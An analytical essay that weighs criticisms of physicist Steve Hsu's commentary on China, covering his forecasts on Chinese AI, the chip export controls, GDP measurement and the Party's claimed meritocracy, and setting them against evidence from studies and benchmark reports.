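# Criticisms of Steve Hsu's China commentary and his replies

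## What Hsu says about China and why he is called pro-China

Steve Hsu, an American company founder and professor of theoretical physics at Michigan State University, has argued for some twenty years that China will match or pass the United States. He has blogged since 2004 and hosts *Manifold*, a podcast on science, technology and world politics. He grew up in Iowa, in a family with ties to the Kuomintang (KMT), the Nationalist party that lost the Chinese civil war to the Communists. His father studied in Kunming, in south-west China, at a university that existed only in wartime. In 2024 Hsu found his father's name there, on a stone memorial to students who had volunteered for the Nationalist army to fight the Japanese. Hsu says the CIA's venture fund invested in his first company, which made encryption software, and that the company built tools to defeat the internet firewall China was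 putting up in the early 2000s.

Hsu thinks that competition between the United States and China will matter more than anything else in human affairs over the next twenty years. He estimates that the Chinese economy is about one and a half times the size of the American one at purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries, and perhaps twice the size if physical goods count for more than services. He says that China has closed almost every technological gap with the rest of the world. He thinks the American and allied export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China have only helped Chinese chipmakers. In a 2024 interview, he said that containment, a policy of limiting China's economic, technological and military rise, would fail short of a third world war. He also credits China with a long tradition of choosing able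 officials, though he said in the same interview that he did not "particularly like the autocratic nature of the system".

### Two labels, two questions

In November 2024 Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist who writes about AI, called Hsu "a long-time China hawk" in a comment that Larks (2024) reposted on a forum for effective altruists, in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Hsu has also denied being pro-China, so other people evidently call him that. The two labels seem to contradict each other, because a China hawk, in the ordinary sense, sees China as a serious threat and usually favours firm measures to limit its power.

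The oddity comes from treating two questions as one. The first is how strong China is and will become. The second is how hostile its aims are: whether its leaders want to dominate or harm the United States, or mainly want their own country to be rich, secure and influential. Someone can think China is hostile but brittle, or formidable but not especially hostile. Hsu seems to have separated the two questions since childhood. He told the economist Yasheng Huang that he used to say to his father that at least the Communists were making China strong again. During the Cultural Revolution, his father would shake his head and tell him how terrible they were.

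Hsu rates China's strength more highly than many hawks do. In February 2022 he told Richard Hanania, a fellow podcaster, in *The Future of Humanity Is IVF Babies and Chinese Domination*, that China was probably much less fragile than some American "war hawks" would like to think. He said that China had four times the American population and that its economy might grow to twice the size of America's within his lifetime. He also said that the United States already trailed China and Russia in several areas of conventional weaponry.

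Hsu says less about China's aims, and what he says is milder. He told Hanania that most Americans probably have no strong reason to fear or despise the Chinese Communist Party. Two years later he argued that American politicians on both the left and right can easily portray China as bent on enslaving Americans because their voters know so little about it, and he attributed some of this to racism or, more mildly, ignorance. When he explains the rivalry, he mostly describes American motives. He says the United States liked free trade while it dominated the world economy and stopped liking it once a real competitor appeared. He leans towards that explanation over the one American officials would give, which is that China's state subsidies are unfair and its growing military power calls for protection. A listener who holds the official view could easily hear this as taking China's side.

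Hsu does accept some chance that China is hostile, though. He told Hanania that military planners have to imagine the worst case, and that those who warn that the United States ignored a rival while it fought in Iraq and Afghanistan are "completely right". He objects when newspapers and intelligence agencies turn the planners' worst case into what the public expects. So he and the hawks disagree largely about how likely it is that China means harm. Hsu considers it an unlikely risk worth insuring against, while hawks consider it closer to the most likely case.

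Gwern's stated reason for calling Hsu a "hawk" was that Hsu had spent years "talking up" Chinese science and technology and predicting that China would overtake the West "any moment now". The label describes Hsu's view of China's capabilities, and nothing in the comment concerns what he thinks Beijing wants. The label also helped Gwern argue that China is not racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), because that observation carries more weight if it comes from someone who usually rates China highly.

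Gwern's phrase "any moment now" implies that Hsu keeps predicting an imminent Chinese victory that doesn't happen. Gwern cited no dated forecast by Hsu, so the criticism is hard to check. Hsu described a more gradual change to Hanania. He said his projections about growth rates and their consequences, which went back fifteen or twenty years, had largely come true.

This is also about as close as published criticism of Hsu's views on China comes to naming him. An ordinary web search turns up only one named critic, Gwern, though there may well be more on X, where Hsu posts constantly. Most arguments against his views come from people who dispute those views in general and aren't responding to him.

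### "Simply a realist"

Hsu answered Gwern within days, on X, and a forum user copied the reply under the post by Larks. It had four points, of which the third deals with the label. He accepted that he could pass for a China hawk, in that he had been calling a US-China competition unavoidable for over a decade. But he thought his views "more realistic" than those of most hawks, and he said he tried to stick to "simple descriptive analysis" and not get distracted by "normative midwit stuff". ("Midwit" is internet slang for someone of middling intelligence who thinks himself clever.)

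Hsu replied to the opposite label, that he is pro-China, in July 2025 on the podcast of the geneticist and writer Razib Khan. *Steve Hsu* (Khan, 2025) presented China as an economic, military and political rival of the United States. According to Khan's summary, Hsu, "a proud Iowan", rejected the label and called himself a realist who thinks it important to face China head on and assess its strengths candidly. Khan does not name anyone who had called Hsu pro-China. The setting was friendly, as Hsu (2024) had written that the two had known each other for about twenty years.

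One exchange from that interview shows Hsu's realist stance in practice. Commentators often cite China's collapsing birth rate as a reason to expect decline. Hsu replied that the Chinese already born this century form a large and much better educated workforce that will sustain the country for another thirty or forty years, so the damage from today's low birth rate will arrive a generation from now. Khan calls this demographic inertia. The argument is about timing and numbers, and whether it is right doesn't depend on one's opinion of the Communist Party.

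Hsu's commentary is partly just description, and it includes many problems that someone promoting China would leave out. Talking to the British podcaster Alf in September 2024, he called China's property bubble probably the biggest of all time, said the state-owned part of the economy was sclerotic, and warned that if Xi Jinping has a wrong idea, he can push the country a long way in the wrong direction. Two months later, in an episode recorded in a Shanghai hotel room, Hsu described a "mafia-like" culture in Chinese physics, where promotions are tied to counts of papers and citations, and senior professors push their own former students.

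But the same recordings contain a good deal of judgement. Hsu calls the Biden administration's chip controls "very stupid". He told Alf that the "best outcome" is for Americans to accept that China will have more influence and a larger share of world markets, since the United States can stay extremely prosperous anyway. That is policy advice, and it follows only if a stronger China would leave the United States free to keep prospering, which depends on China's aims as well as its strength. Hsu argues about China's strength at length, with numbers, but says much less about its aims, which is where hawks disagree with him. He calls the question of aims "normative", but what Beijing intends is also a matter of fact, though harder to measure.

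### How he thinks one should learn about China

Hsu opens the episode "Letter from Shanghai" with what he calls the "knowledge problem". China is far away, he says, and most Westerners don't know its language. It also changes so fast that even the world's leading expert of ten or fifteen years ago would now be badly miscalibrated if they had since stopped paying attention. He adds that the Western press filters what it reports, and finds it strange that people who distrust the newspapers on Gaza or Russia believe whatever *The Economist*, the *Financial Times* or *The New York Times* prints about China. He advises anyone who relies on such papers to hold opinions about China with very wide error bars, and everyone else to go there or, failing that, to watch travel videos on YouTube.

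Hsu's warning about stale knowledge is sound, and it applies to some of his opponents. In *The State of Chinese AI*, Gwern made a bleak case about Chinese AI, then conceded that China is far away and that he knows no Mandarin. The warning also applied to Hsu, as he more or less admitted, because before autumn 2024 he had last been in China in 2019. He has since followed his own rule, and in March 2026 he was recording from Shenzhen and reporting on visits to Beijing and Shanghai.

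His case against the press is weaker. He argues mostly by analogy that because the papers were wrong about Russian interference in the 2016 American election and about the Brexit campaign, they are probably wrong about China. Even if he is right about both examples, they do not show which stories about China are false or in which direction they err. He also uses the press more than his advice implies. Play Podcasts' episode list for *Manifold* includes July 2024 show notes that refer listeners to an *Economist* article on Chinese language models, and a 2025 interview with Patrick McGee, a *Financial Times* reporter, about his book on Apple in China.

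Three weeks in China can teach a visitor a lot about trains, phone payments, prices and whether people leave laptops unattended in cafés, and Hsu is an informative witness on these subjects. But he relies far too much on this kind of observation when he discusses Xinjiang. He calls the reports of genocide there ridiculous because, he says, foreigners have cycled and scootered across the region talking to Uyghurs and would surely have noticed the tension. Those reports concern detention and the suppression of births. A cyclist on a public road would not expect to see either, and a local who feared detention would have good reason not to mention it to a stranger with a camera.

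Hsu described a better method than this to Hanania in 2022. Both men had concluded that an outsider should judge how well the Chinese system works by following important measures over many years, rather than by reasoning it out or taking a specialist's word for it. Hsu does this for the size of the economy, pointing to electricity and steel. Anyone can look up the same figures and argue about which ones matter, which isn't possible with much of what he reports from his travels.

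Confidentiality is one reason Hsu is called pro-China. In the Shanghai episode, he repeatedly tells listeners that he cannot give them the full story of his meetings with venture capitalists and technologists in Beijing, or of what he learned about SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, and SMEE, which makes chip-printing machines. Instead, he describes a mood of "quiet confidence" that nothing the United States does will stop China's rise. Without the evidence, listeners cannot tell whether that confidence is based on a working machine or on morale. It is not improper for Hsu to keep private conversations private, and an investor or founder who talks freely in them may well be telling him something true.

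A story from the same trip suggests how weak private confirmation can be as evidence. Western enthusiasts have long speculated that the physicist Yu Min, the father of the Chinese hydrogen bomb, found a design different from the American one and perhaps better. Hsu asked professors at the Chinese Academy of Sciences about the rumour, and said afterwards that someone who "claimed to know" had confirmed it. As far as he could tell, no one in the group did classified work. To his credit, Hsu was candid about this, but the confirmation is still hearsay about a state secret.

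Hsu mostly hears about China from professors, founders, investors and officials. After his seminar in Shanghai, for example, the senior professors took him to a private dining room while the students and postdocs ate in the cafeteria. He regretted that he never got to finish talking to the young Indian physicist who had asked the sharpest questions. Hsu's contacts know things that others do not, and they sometimes criticise their country, as when professors complained to him about the mafia culture. But they can all be wrong together. Hsu himself told Alf that fifteen years earlier, very senior people he knew in Chinese government and business openly predicted that the country would go on liberalising, and were very confident that the limit on a leader's terms would last. Xi then abolished it, so Hsu's well-placed contacts had misled him on the most important political question of the period.

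The last objection is that his podcast guests mostly agree with him. The episode list on Play Podcasts for the two years from June 2024 partly supports this. The regulars are people who share his outlook or invest in Chinese technology. Alf, whose podcast covers what Hsu calls "the decline of the US empire", appears in six joint episodes. Taylor Ogan, who runs a fund in Shenzhen that invests in Chinese technology companies, appears twice, the second time under the title "Shenzhen is the Technology Capital of the World". TP Huang, who analyses Chinese military technology on X, appeared in 2025 to discuss the air battle between India and Pakistan, and according to Hsu's old blog he had already been a guest three times by January 2024.

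Hsu also has more sceptical guests on, usually once. Besides McGee, Play Podcasts lists the writer Dan Wang, in an episode called "Industrial Maximalism and Its Discontents". Industrial maximalism is the view that China should keep and expand every kind of manufacturing, even at low profit. Another clear sceptic is Yasheng Huang, who teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His 2023 book, *The Rise and Fall of the East*, traces Chinese autocracy to the imperial civil service exams, and he told Hsu that Chinese innovation would slow as scientific ties with the West shrank. Hsu introduced him as one of "the most balanced and well informed" analysts of the Chinese economy and pushed back only gently, saying that today's exams teach useful science and that China still has a lively market economy, which seemed to him quite unlike the imperial past.

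Critics of Beijing do appear on *Manifold*, but defenders of Washington's policy are harder to find. None of the episode descriptions on Play Podcasts for those two years mentions a guest who came to argue for containment or export controls. Hsu's claim that the chip controls backfired seems to have gone largely unopposed on the show, though it is the claim a hawk would challenge hardest.

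## Does he overrate China's AI, chips and economy?

### What Hsu reported about AI, and how Gwern read it

In November 2024, Gwern called Hsu a hawk and cited his trip report from Shanghai as evidence that China was not trying to build AGI first. He interpreted the "quiet confidence" Hsu had met as a kind of apathy. If anything important happened in America, China would catch up a few years later and win on cost. Gwern argued that nobody was investing heavily and that there was "no Chinese Manhattan Project". That would make China a fast follower, a country that lets others make a breakthrough, then copies it and produces it at scale.

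Hsu himself described a more active China. He said the people he met thought China would get its AI training done and was "not going to fall way behind in the race for AGI or ASI" (artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability). He also said China had national plans to build the data centres, power them and make their chips at home. But he added that the Chinese "may not fully catch up" and might wait years for a machine for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the process used to print the most advanced chips. China cannot buy these machines abroad, but Hsu said the Chinese were "not really worried" about it.

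A forum user called 1a3orn posted this passage under the comment that Larks had shared, and called Gwern's version a "somewhat lossy reflection" of it. That understates the error, because the passage described national planning and Gwern reported that there was no plan. Gwern described the mood more accurately, since people who may not fully catch up and don't mind do sound like followers.

Hsu's clarification, whose third point dealt with the "hawk" label, spent its other three on this dispute:

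- **Point 1.** The "mafia" habits he had described in Chinese science exist in the West too. Italian academics first used the word this way.
- **Point 2.** China is not against big breakthroughs. It will pursue "very obvious wins" in a coordinated way, and he listed AI, semiconductors and new energy technology among them.
- **Point 4.** Government and industry plan together to stay at the frontier of AI, and the quiet confidence covers AI as well as chips. The Chinese are less taken in by "visionaries", whom Hsu equated with grifters, so fewer of them expect AI to bring either doom or a sudden leap into a new age. He was certain that nobody at the top of government does.

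Point 4 contradicts Gwern's conclusion but is consistent with part of his argument. If no senior official expects AGI to change everything, China can plan hard for AI without racing in the American sense. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, gave a US congressional commission a similar account in April 2026 in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*. He said American companies were racing to build the most capable systems at any cost, while China was trying to spread cheap, freely available models as widely as possible. He also reported that China had not yet bought any of the AI chips Washington had cleared for sale late in 2025. A government that thought the race would be over in two or three years would probably have bought them.

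### Scoring the two forecasts

In the same month Gwern laid out an "extreme bear case" on Chinese AI, for the sake of argument. He wrote that smuggled chips reach China in small lots scattered among many owners, while training a leading model takes one owner with one large, tightly connected data centre running for three months or more. Chinese labs therefore copy what the West has already shown to work, he argued, and investors and founders had little appetite for risk. In this scenario, China would always be "just 6 months behind", even if the sanctions ended. He then gave readers questions to ask 6, 12 and 18 months later.

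For May 2025, Gwern asked where the research result that everyone was rushing to imitate had come from, and whether people were reading the papers in Mandarin. He did badly on this test, because in January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and Western groups hurried to reproduce it. He was partly right, since the paper was in English and OpenAI had shown a reasoning model first. But two months before R1 came out, he had written that Chinese labs were producing no exciting models.

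Hsu asked whether the world's best AI data centre was in mainland China in November 2025, and it was not. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, said that the AI chips Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026 would not be enough to fill Colossus 2, a single data centre that Elon Musk was building. Also in November 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, lagged behind the leading American models.

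He asked whether people in May 2026 were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was undeniably better. They weren't, and CAISI's tests in April had put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced two months after Gwern's last deadline, was a harder test of his case. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, or building the part of a website that users see. It did less well on other tasks. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that it scored about 39% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, far behind the leaders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary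 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it significantly weaker than the newest leading models at hacking tasks. Even on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind overall, with a median guess of six.

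Others describe the gap as almost nothing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) said it "has closed almost completely", and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October. A small percentage gap and a lag of several months can both be right, because many benchmarks have a ceiling. Once the best models answer most questions correctly, a model from half a year earlier scores only a little lower. The difference in scores widens again on harder tests.

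Lag in months is the better measure for this dispute, because both men made their forecasts in terms of time. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6 on the index, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, from April of that year, though the margins of error overlap. A rough substitute for 2026 is the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, since Lohn says Chinese companies now lead among open models. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average.

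So Hsu's forecast that China would not fall way behind has held up, though it was easy to meet because he never said how far "way behind" was. After DeepSeek's success he said more specifically that any gap was probably "six months or less", which was a little generous to China. But he did not say in either recording that China was about to overtake America in AI, so Gwern's jibe about "any moment now" doesn't fit what he said on this subject.

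Gwern and Hsu forecast nearly the same gap, but Gwern saw a country stuck six months behind as a failure, while Hsu saw it as good enough. They differ more on whether China can stay that close. Gwern expected this to get harder as each generation of models took more chips to train, and the 2026 evidence favours him. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two leading Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. DeepSeek has admitted that it lacks the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

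Chinese labs also make up for missing chips with distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that the methods are growing more sophisticated. Distillation can keep a lab close to the leader at low cost, but only while the leader keeps improving its models and the lab can still get their answers. In late November 2026, Chinese labs' access to both distillation and overseas computing looked uncertain. Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it lost all access to overseas computing, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models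 may fall behind*, put the possible lag at up to nine months. These are warnings, and similar gaps have opened and closed before.

However, Gwern seems to have been wrong about the cause. He thought weak demand was holding China back more than the sanctions were, but a lab that can't serve its customers because it lacks chips has plenty of demand. He also doubted that smuggled chips would be enough to train a leading model, yet US officials assert that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips.

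### Did the chip controls help China?

Hsu's claim that export controls helped Chinese chipmakers rests on an argument about coordination. It goes roughly like this:

1. A chip factory that buys a tool from an established Western or Japanese supplier knows that the tool works. A new Chinese tool may ruin wafers and cost the factory far more than it saves.
2. The Chinese toolmaker can only fix its faults by seeing the tool run in real factories, and it needs sales to pay for the work.
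3. Every factory would gain from having a good local supplier, but each would rather let another factory go first. So they all keep buying foreign tools, and the local ones stay bad.
4. When Washington cuts off the foreign tools, or credibly threatens to, waiting stops being safe. The factories turn to local suppliers together, and the suppliers get money, customers and practice all at once.

A game theorist would say that the industry had two stable states and that the controls pushed it from one to the other. The logic is sound, and Hsu is right that even the threat of a ban can have this effect. But the argument doesn't show how fast the local tools improve or how good they get. It also works best where a Chinese firm already makes something close to the foreign product, and there was no passable local EUV machine for the factories to adopt.

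The best-known early sign of Chinese success, the phone Huawei launched in August 2023 with an advanced chip made in China by SMIC, is also weaker evidence for Hsu than it looks. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) declared in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the sanctions had failed, by which they meant that the controls leaked. SMIC was still importing nearly every kind of Western and Japanese tool it wanted, supposedly to make older chips, and was printing the advanced ones on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Chinese factories had not yet had to rely on Chinese tools, so this success can't be credited to the coordination Hsu describes.

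The same analysts forecast that, if the rules stayed as they were, SMIC would make a true 5-nanometre chip for Huawei in 2025 or 2026. (The number is a label for a generation of chipmaking, and smaller is newer.) The rules tightened the following month, so the forecast was never fairly tested. They also calculated that SMIC's likely 7-nanometre capacity could in principle yield over ten million Nvidia-sized AI chips a year, but actual output has been far lower.

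In the ChinaTalk interview, McGuire gave figures for how far short it fell in 2025. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips that year, and a Bloomberg report implied about 300,000. Nvidia was making about five million, each five or six times as powerful, so its total output of computing power was roughly 80 to 150 times Huawei's. McGuire also compared the two companies' published plans. Huawei did not expect to beat its current best chip until the end of 2027, when Nvidia's best would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. To match Nvidia's total computing power that year, Huawei would have to make around 200 million chips.

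McGuire worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, so he is defending a policy he helped make, and he says himself that nobody outside China knows Huawei's production for certain. He was also responding to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had said China was "nanoseconds behind", rather than to Hsu. But even if his estimate were off by a factor of ten, the gap would be enormous. China has kept its models close to America's partly because its labs use Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled, and computing power rented abroad as well as Huawei chips.

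Huawei's history is the strongest evidence against Hsu's view, which he says he also hears from many people in China, that the controls have "only helped Chinese companies". According to McGuire, Huawei designed what was on paper the world's most powerful AI chip in 2019, and TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, made it. Then Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and its next one compared much worse with rival chips than the 2019 one had. The controls probably helped SMIC and Chinese toolmakers by giving them a captive market, but they hurt Huawei's AI chip business and the labs that need its products.

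In *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) separates the ban on selling China chipmaking equipment from the ban on selling it finished AI chips. He calls the equipment ban a "stunning success" and says it is the only reason anyone still argues about the chip ban, presumably because a China that could make its own Nvidia-class chips wouldn't need to buy any. Huang had argued that China could wire together more of its older chips. Smith replied that if this worked as well, AI companies would not pay Nvidia such huge premiums. He too was answering Huang and does not mention Hsu, whose argument is mainly about the equipment ban, which Smith thinks has worked best.

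Hsu's argument also has an internal difficulty. In September 2024 he told Alf that a sufficiently powerful government can "force the whole system to pivot" when market incentives point the wrong way, and that China's government is willing to do so. If so, Beijing could have ordered its factories to buy Chinese tools without the American controls. It now seems to be doing something similar with AI chips, steering companies towards domestic ones even though, as Lohn says, this means shortages in the near term. Hsu could answer that Chinese firms would have resisted such an order while good foreign tools were on sale, and that American hostility made the need obvious. That is plausible, but it would mean that the controls encouraged a change Beijing might have made anyway.

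The controls are working now, but Hsu may still turn out to be right in the 2030s. They leave China with less computing power at first. If local suppliers improve enough, China may eventually have more than it would have had without the controls, and no longer depend on anyone else. McGuire's comparison suggests this won't happen before 2028, and Hsu himself acknowledged that the EUV machine might take years.

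Whether the controls were "stupid" then depends on how much a temporary lead matters. Hsu recognized this, saying the Biden administration had wrongly assumed that AGI was "right around the corner", so that a few years' delay would be decisive. That was easier to defend in 2024 than in 2026. By April 2026 Smith was considering the argument that Anthropic's Mythos model, with its reported hacking abilities, could be a powerful weapon, and that even a short American lead therefore matters for security. He found this coherent but not a "slam-dunk". If AI keeps advancing at this pace, Hsu's case against the controls is much weaker, even if he is right about how Chinese industry responds to them.

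### How big is the Chinese economy?

The third dispute began when Alf asked Hsu whether the Chinese model was failing. Alf said that people such as Noah Smith had been posting a chart that showed China's GDP shrinking relative to America's since about 2021, at market exchange rates. Smith had not aimed the chart at Hsu, but Hsu answered him by name. He said that Smith might post the chart and later the same day complain that China keeps its currency undervalued. If the currency is undervalued, the chart understates China's economy, perhaps by 20%.

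That is a fair point, but a 20% increase would still leave China's GDP well below America's. According to World Bank figures for 2024, China's GDP was about $18.7 trillion at market exchange rates and America's was about $29.2 trillion. The increase would raise China's GDP from 64% of America's to 77%. To put China ahead, Hsu has to use purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries.

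Hsu is right that China's economy is well ahead of America's at purchasing power parity (PPP), but he overstates the lead. He estimated on his 2024 trip that a given sum buys about twice as much in China as the exchange rate suggests. That almost exactly matches the World Bank's PPP figure for China in 2024, which is about $38 trillion, or 2.04 times the market figure. But China's economy is 64% the size of America's at market rates, so doubling it gives about 1.3 times the American economy. Hsu said 1.5 times, which he described as in line with the World Bank. Doubling would give 1.5 only if China's economy were still three quarters the size of America's at market rates, as it was around 2021.

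Hsu reaches a factor of two by giving more weight to physical production, such as electricity and steel, which he says "cannot be distorted". He asks whether the 5% or 6% that an American estate agent takes from each sale makes the economy stronger. Electricity output supports his estimate, as China generates a little over twice as much as the United States. But China also makes about twelve times as much steel, and nobody thinks its economy is twelve times as large, so the answer depends heavily on which product one picks. Physical output can also mislead because it counts steel in empty tower blocks the same as steel in full ones, and a good deal of China's steel went into its property bubble.

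He has a stronger case that the chart does not show the Chinese model failing. After 2021 the dollar rose against the yuan, and prices rose much faster in America than in China. Those two changes account for the whole fall, so the chart alone cannot show that China is falling behind in what it produces. Adjusted for inflation, China's official figures show its economy growing by about 5% a year in 2023 and 2024, against a little under 3% for America's. A hawk can still doubt the official growth figures, and flat prices are themselves a sign of weak spending after the property crash.

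Each measure suits a different purpose. Market exchange rates show what China can buy from the rest of the world, including oil, foreign companies and Nvidia chips, and how much its market is worth to foreign sellers. PPP is better for comparing living standards, or how many engineers and soldiers a government can pay at home. Counts of physical goods are best for judging whether a country can build ships or power stations quickly, but the goods counted have to be relevant, since steel tonnage is informative about shipbuilding but almost useless for judging AI chips.

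These totals don't measure how rich the average Chinese person is. China's economy is 1.3 times as large as America's at PPP, but China has about four times as many people, so its output per person is just under a third of the American figure.

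## Does he flatter the Chinese system of government?

Hsu gives China's officials much of the credit for its growth. He told Hanania in 2022 that the Communist Party runs a "very long timescale meritocracy". He said that anyone in its top 300 or so has had to do something like run a city of ten million or a province the size of Germany, and that reaching that level takes 20 or 30 years. Along the way, officials move between local government, state-owned companies and technical projects. His example was the head of Zhejiang province, who had earlier led the crewed space programme. A separate branch of the Party investigates officials for bribes and faked growth figures.

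Talking to Alf two years later, Hsu explained how this produces new industries. Beijing sets priorities, such as jet engines or semiconductors, and lets mayors and governors decide how to pursue them. A mayor may offer a promising company free land, a building and flats for its researchers. If the company does well, the mayor boasts of it in Beijing and is promoted. Hsu called this "almost like a venture capital system", because each regional leader chooses which companies to back. In *Venture Capital and Technology in China with Bohan Lou*, he again described priorities set at the top and "insanely competitive" markets below. He accepts that there is waste. So many local governments backed electric-car makers that he expects perhaps half the companies to fail.

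The comparison fits how officials choose investments better than what happens afterwards. A venture capitalist who keeps backing losers runs out of investors. A mayor spends public money, often changes jobs before anyone knows whether the factory will make money, and has good reason to keep a failing local employer alive. Hsu mentions this last problem himself, in the case of coal-mining provinces. His success story is also less well supported than it sounds. He says the official who subsidised DJI, the Shenzhen drone maker, got promoted, but he doesn't name the official, and a moment later he guesses at what "whoever was in charge" must be telling people in Beijing.

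Hsu sees an underlying Confucian culture, thousands of years old, in which officials are expected to pass hard exams and set an example by their conduct. He thinks this culture is deeply rooted, while communism is shallow and could eventually disappear. The history is less continuous than that. As American Affairs recounts, the imperial exams began under the Sui dynasty, around the year 600, and ended in 1905, when critics saw them as the relic of a political culture that had failed to defend China. In 1966 Mao's government suspended even the university entrance exam, for eleven years. The tradition may make good government more likely, but it can't guarantee it, because rulers can set the tradition aside.

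Hsu raises many of the objections himself. He told Hanania that the two of them had been painting a favourable picture, and that plenty of cynical Chinese would call the Party totally corrupt and say that only private companies create value. He advised anyone who lacked the time or the language skills to study the question to adopt a "low confidence perspective", allowing some chance that the system is fragile. He thought the Party's investigators were probably doing their job at the time, but could imagine periods when they wouldn't be. When Hanania asked what to read, Hsu suggested the investor Eric X. Li and the political philosopher Daniel Bell, but warned that Li was something of an apologist and that Westerners would say the same of Bell.

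He also grants that Xi Jinping can take China far in a wrong direction, which is one danger of the autocracy he says he dislikes. But he doesn't connect this to his account of the meritocracy. The tests he describes apply to everyone except the top leader, and the investigators answer to him. Since 2018, when Xi had the presidential term limit removed, no rule has obliged anyone to replace him.

That change also upset the forecast of steady liberalisation that Hsu had heard from his senior contacts, but he hasn't given up on it. He points out that South Korea and Taiwan grew under strongmen and became democracies later, and says China could loosen up twenty years from now, once Xi has gone. He imagines something like Singapore, perhaps beginning with local elections of the kind the Party was trying out fifteen years ago. But South Korea and Taiwan began to democratise in the late 1980s, when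 they were poorer per head than China is today, so China seems to have passed any income at which one-party rule softens. It has become more autocratic as it has grown richer.

### Do results win promotion?

Bell defines political meritocracy as a system with leaders of above-average ability and virtue and a selection mechanism designed to choose them. Virtue is hard to measure, so researchers have mostly tested whether officials whose territory grows faster get promoted. They are not responding to Hsu, who told Hanania he was no "super expert" on the subject.

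*Political Turnover and Economic Performance*, a 2005 paper by Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou, contains the classic result for Hsu's side. They followed 254 provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 and found that those with faster growth were more likely to win promotion and less likely to lose their posts. Average growth over a leader's whole time in office mattered more than growth in the latest year, which fits Hsu's picture of slow, patient testing.

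Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (2012). They ranked the members of the Central Committee at successive Party congresses and tested what predicted a higher rank. They found that factional ties to top leaders, education and the revenue an official's province collected all did, but that growth did not at any congress since the economic reforms began. The Central Committee and its alternates number between 300 and 400 people, almost exactly the group Hsu was describing, so the finding counts against his claim.

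Later work makes the disagreement less stark. *Political Selection in China* (Ruixue Jia, Masayuki Kudamatsu and David Seim, 2015) found that growth helped provincial leaders win promotion mainly if they already had a connection to someone at the very top. That makes sense if patrons promote only people they trust, but prefer the capable ones among them. *Does Performance Matter?* (Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan, 2018) compared provinces, cities and counties, and found the link between growth and promotion strongest for county leaders. However, when the economist Michael Wiebe re-ran several well-known studies of city leaders in 2024, he found no robust evidence that growth had won them promotion.

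So Hsu's account may well be true of a county leader, and is probably half true of a well-connected governor. It is least convincing for the top 300, the group he made the claim about. A long rise through the ranks doesn't prove much by itself, because thirty years of postings will weed out many incompetent officials but also reward people who wait their turn and make no enemies. P2P Foundation's *China's Organized Meritocratic Governance System* puts the average age of provincial Party secretaries at about 58, and cites a study of careers from 1994 to 2017 that found a clear seniority effect.

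Rewarding officials for growth also gives them a reason to invent it. Jeremy Wallace, a political scientist, found in *Juking the Stats?* (2016) that provinces' reported growth diverged from their electricity use in years when their leadership changed. In January 2017 the governor of Liaoning, in the north-east, admitted that local governments there had faked their fiscal figures for years.

The investigators Hsu describes catch people, though sometimes only after the harm has occurred. ChinaFile's *A New Book Praises China’s Governance Model, But Overlooks Its Politics*, a response to Bell, cites the case of Yang Dongliang. Yang rose much as Hsu describes, helping to run a huge city as vice-mayor of Tianjin before heading the national work-safety agency. The Party detained him on suspicion of graft in August 2015, days after a chemical warehouse in Tianjin exploded and killed more than 160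 people.

Another critic, in RealClearWorld's *Is China Really a 'Political Meritocracy'?* (2012), called Bell unfair for comparing an ideal of meritocracy with democracy. Hsu is less open to this charge because he prefers to judge by outcomes. Around 2012 a colleague living in China suggested to him that they test the system by watching how fast Beijing's filthy air improved, since the Party's leaders had to breathe it themselves and so had every incentive to clean it. China did very well on this test, with official measurements showing that fine-particle pollution in the city fell by more than 60% between 2013 and 2021. The result is evidence that the state can do what its leaders badly want done, but it is only weak evidence about how those leaders are chosen.

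### Do Chinese people think they live in a democracy?

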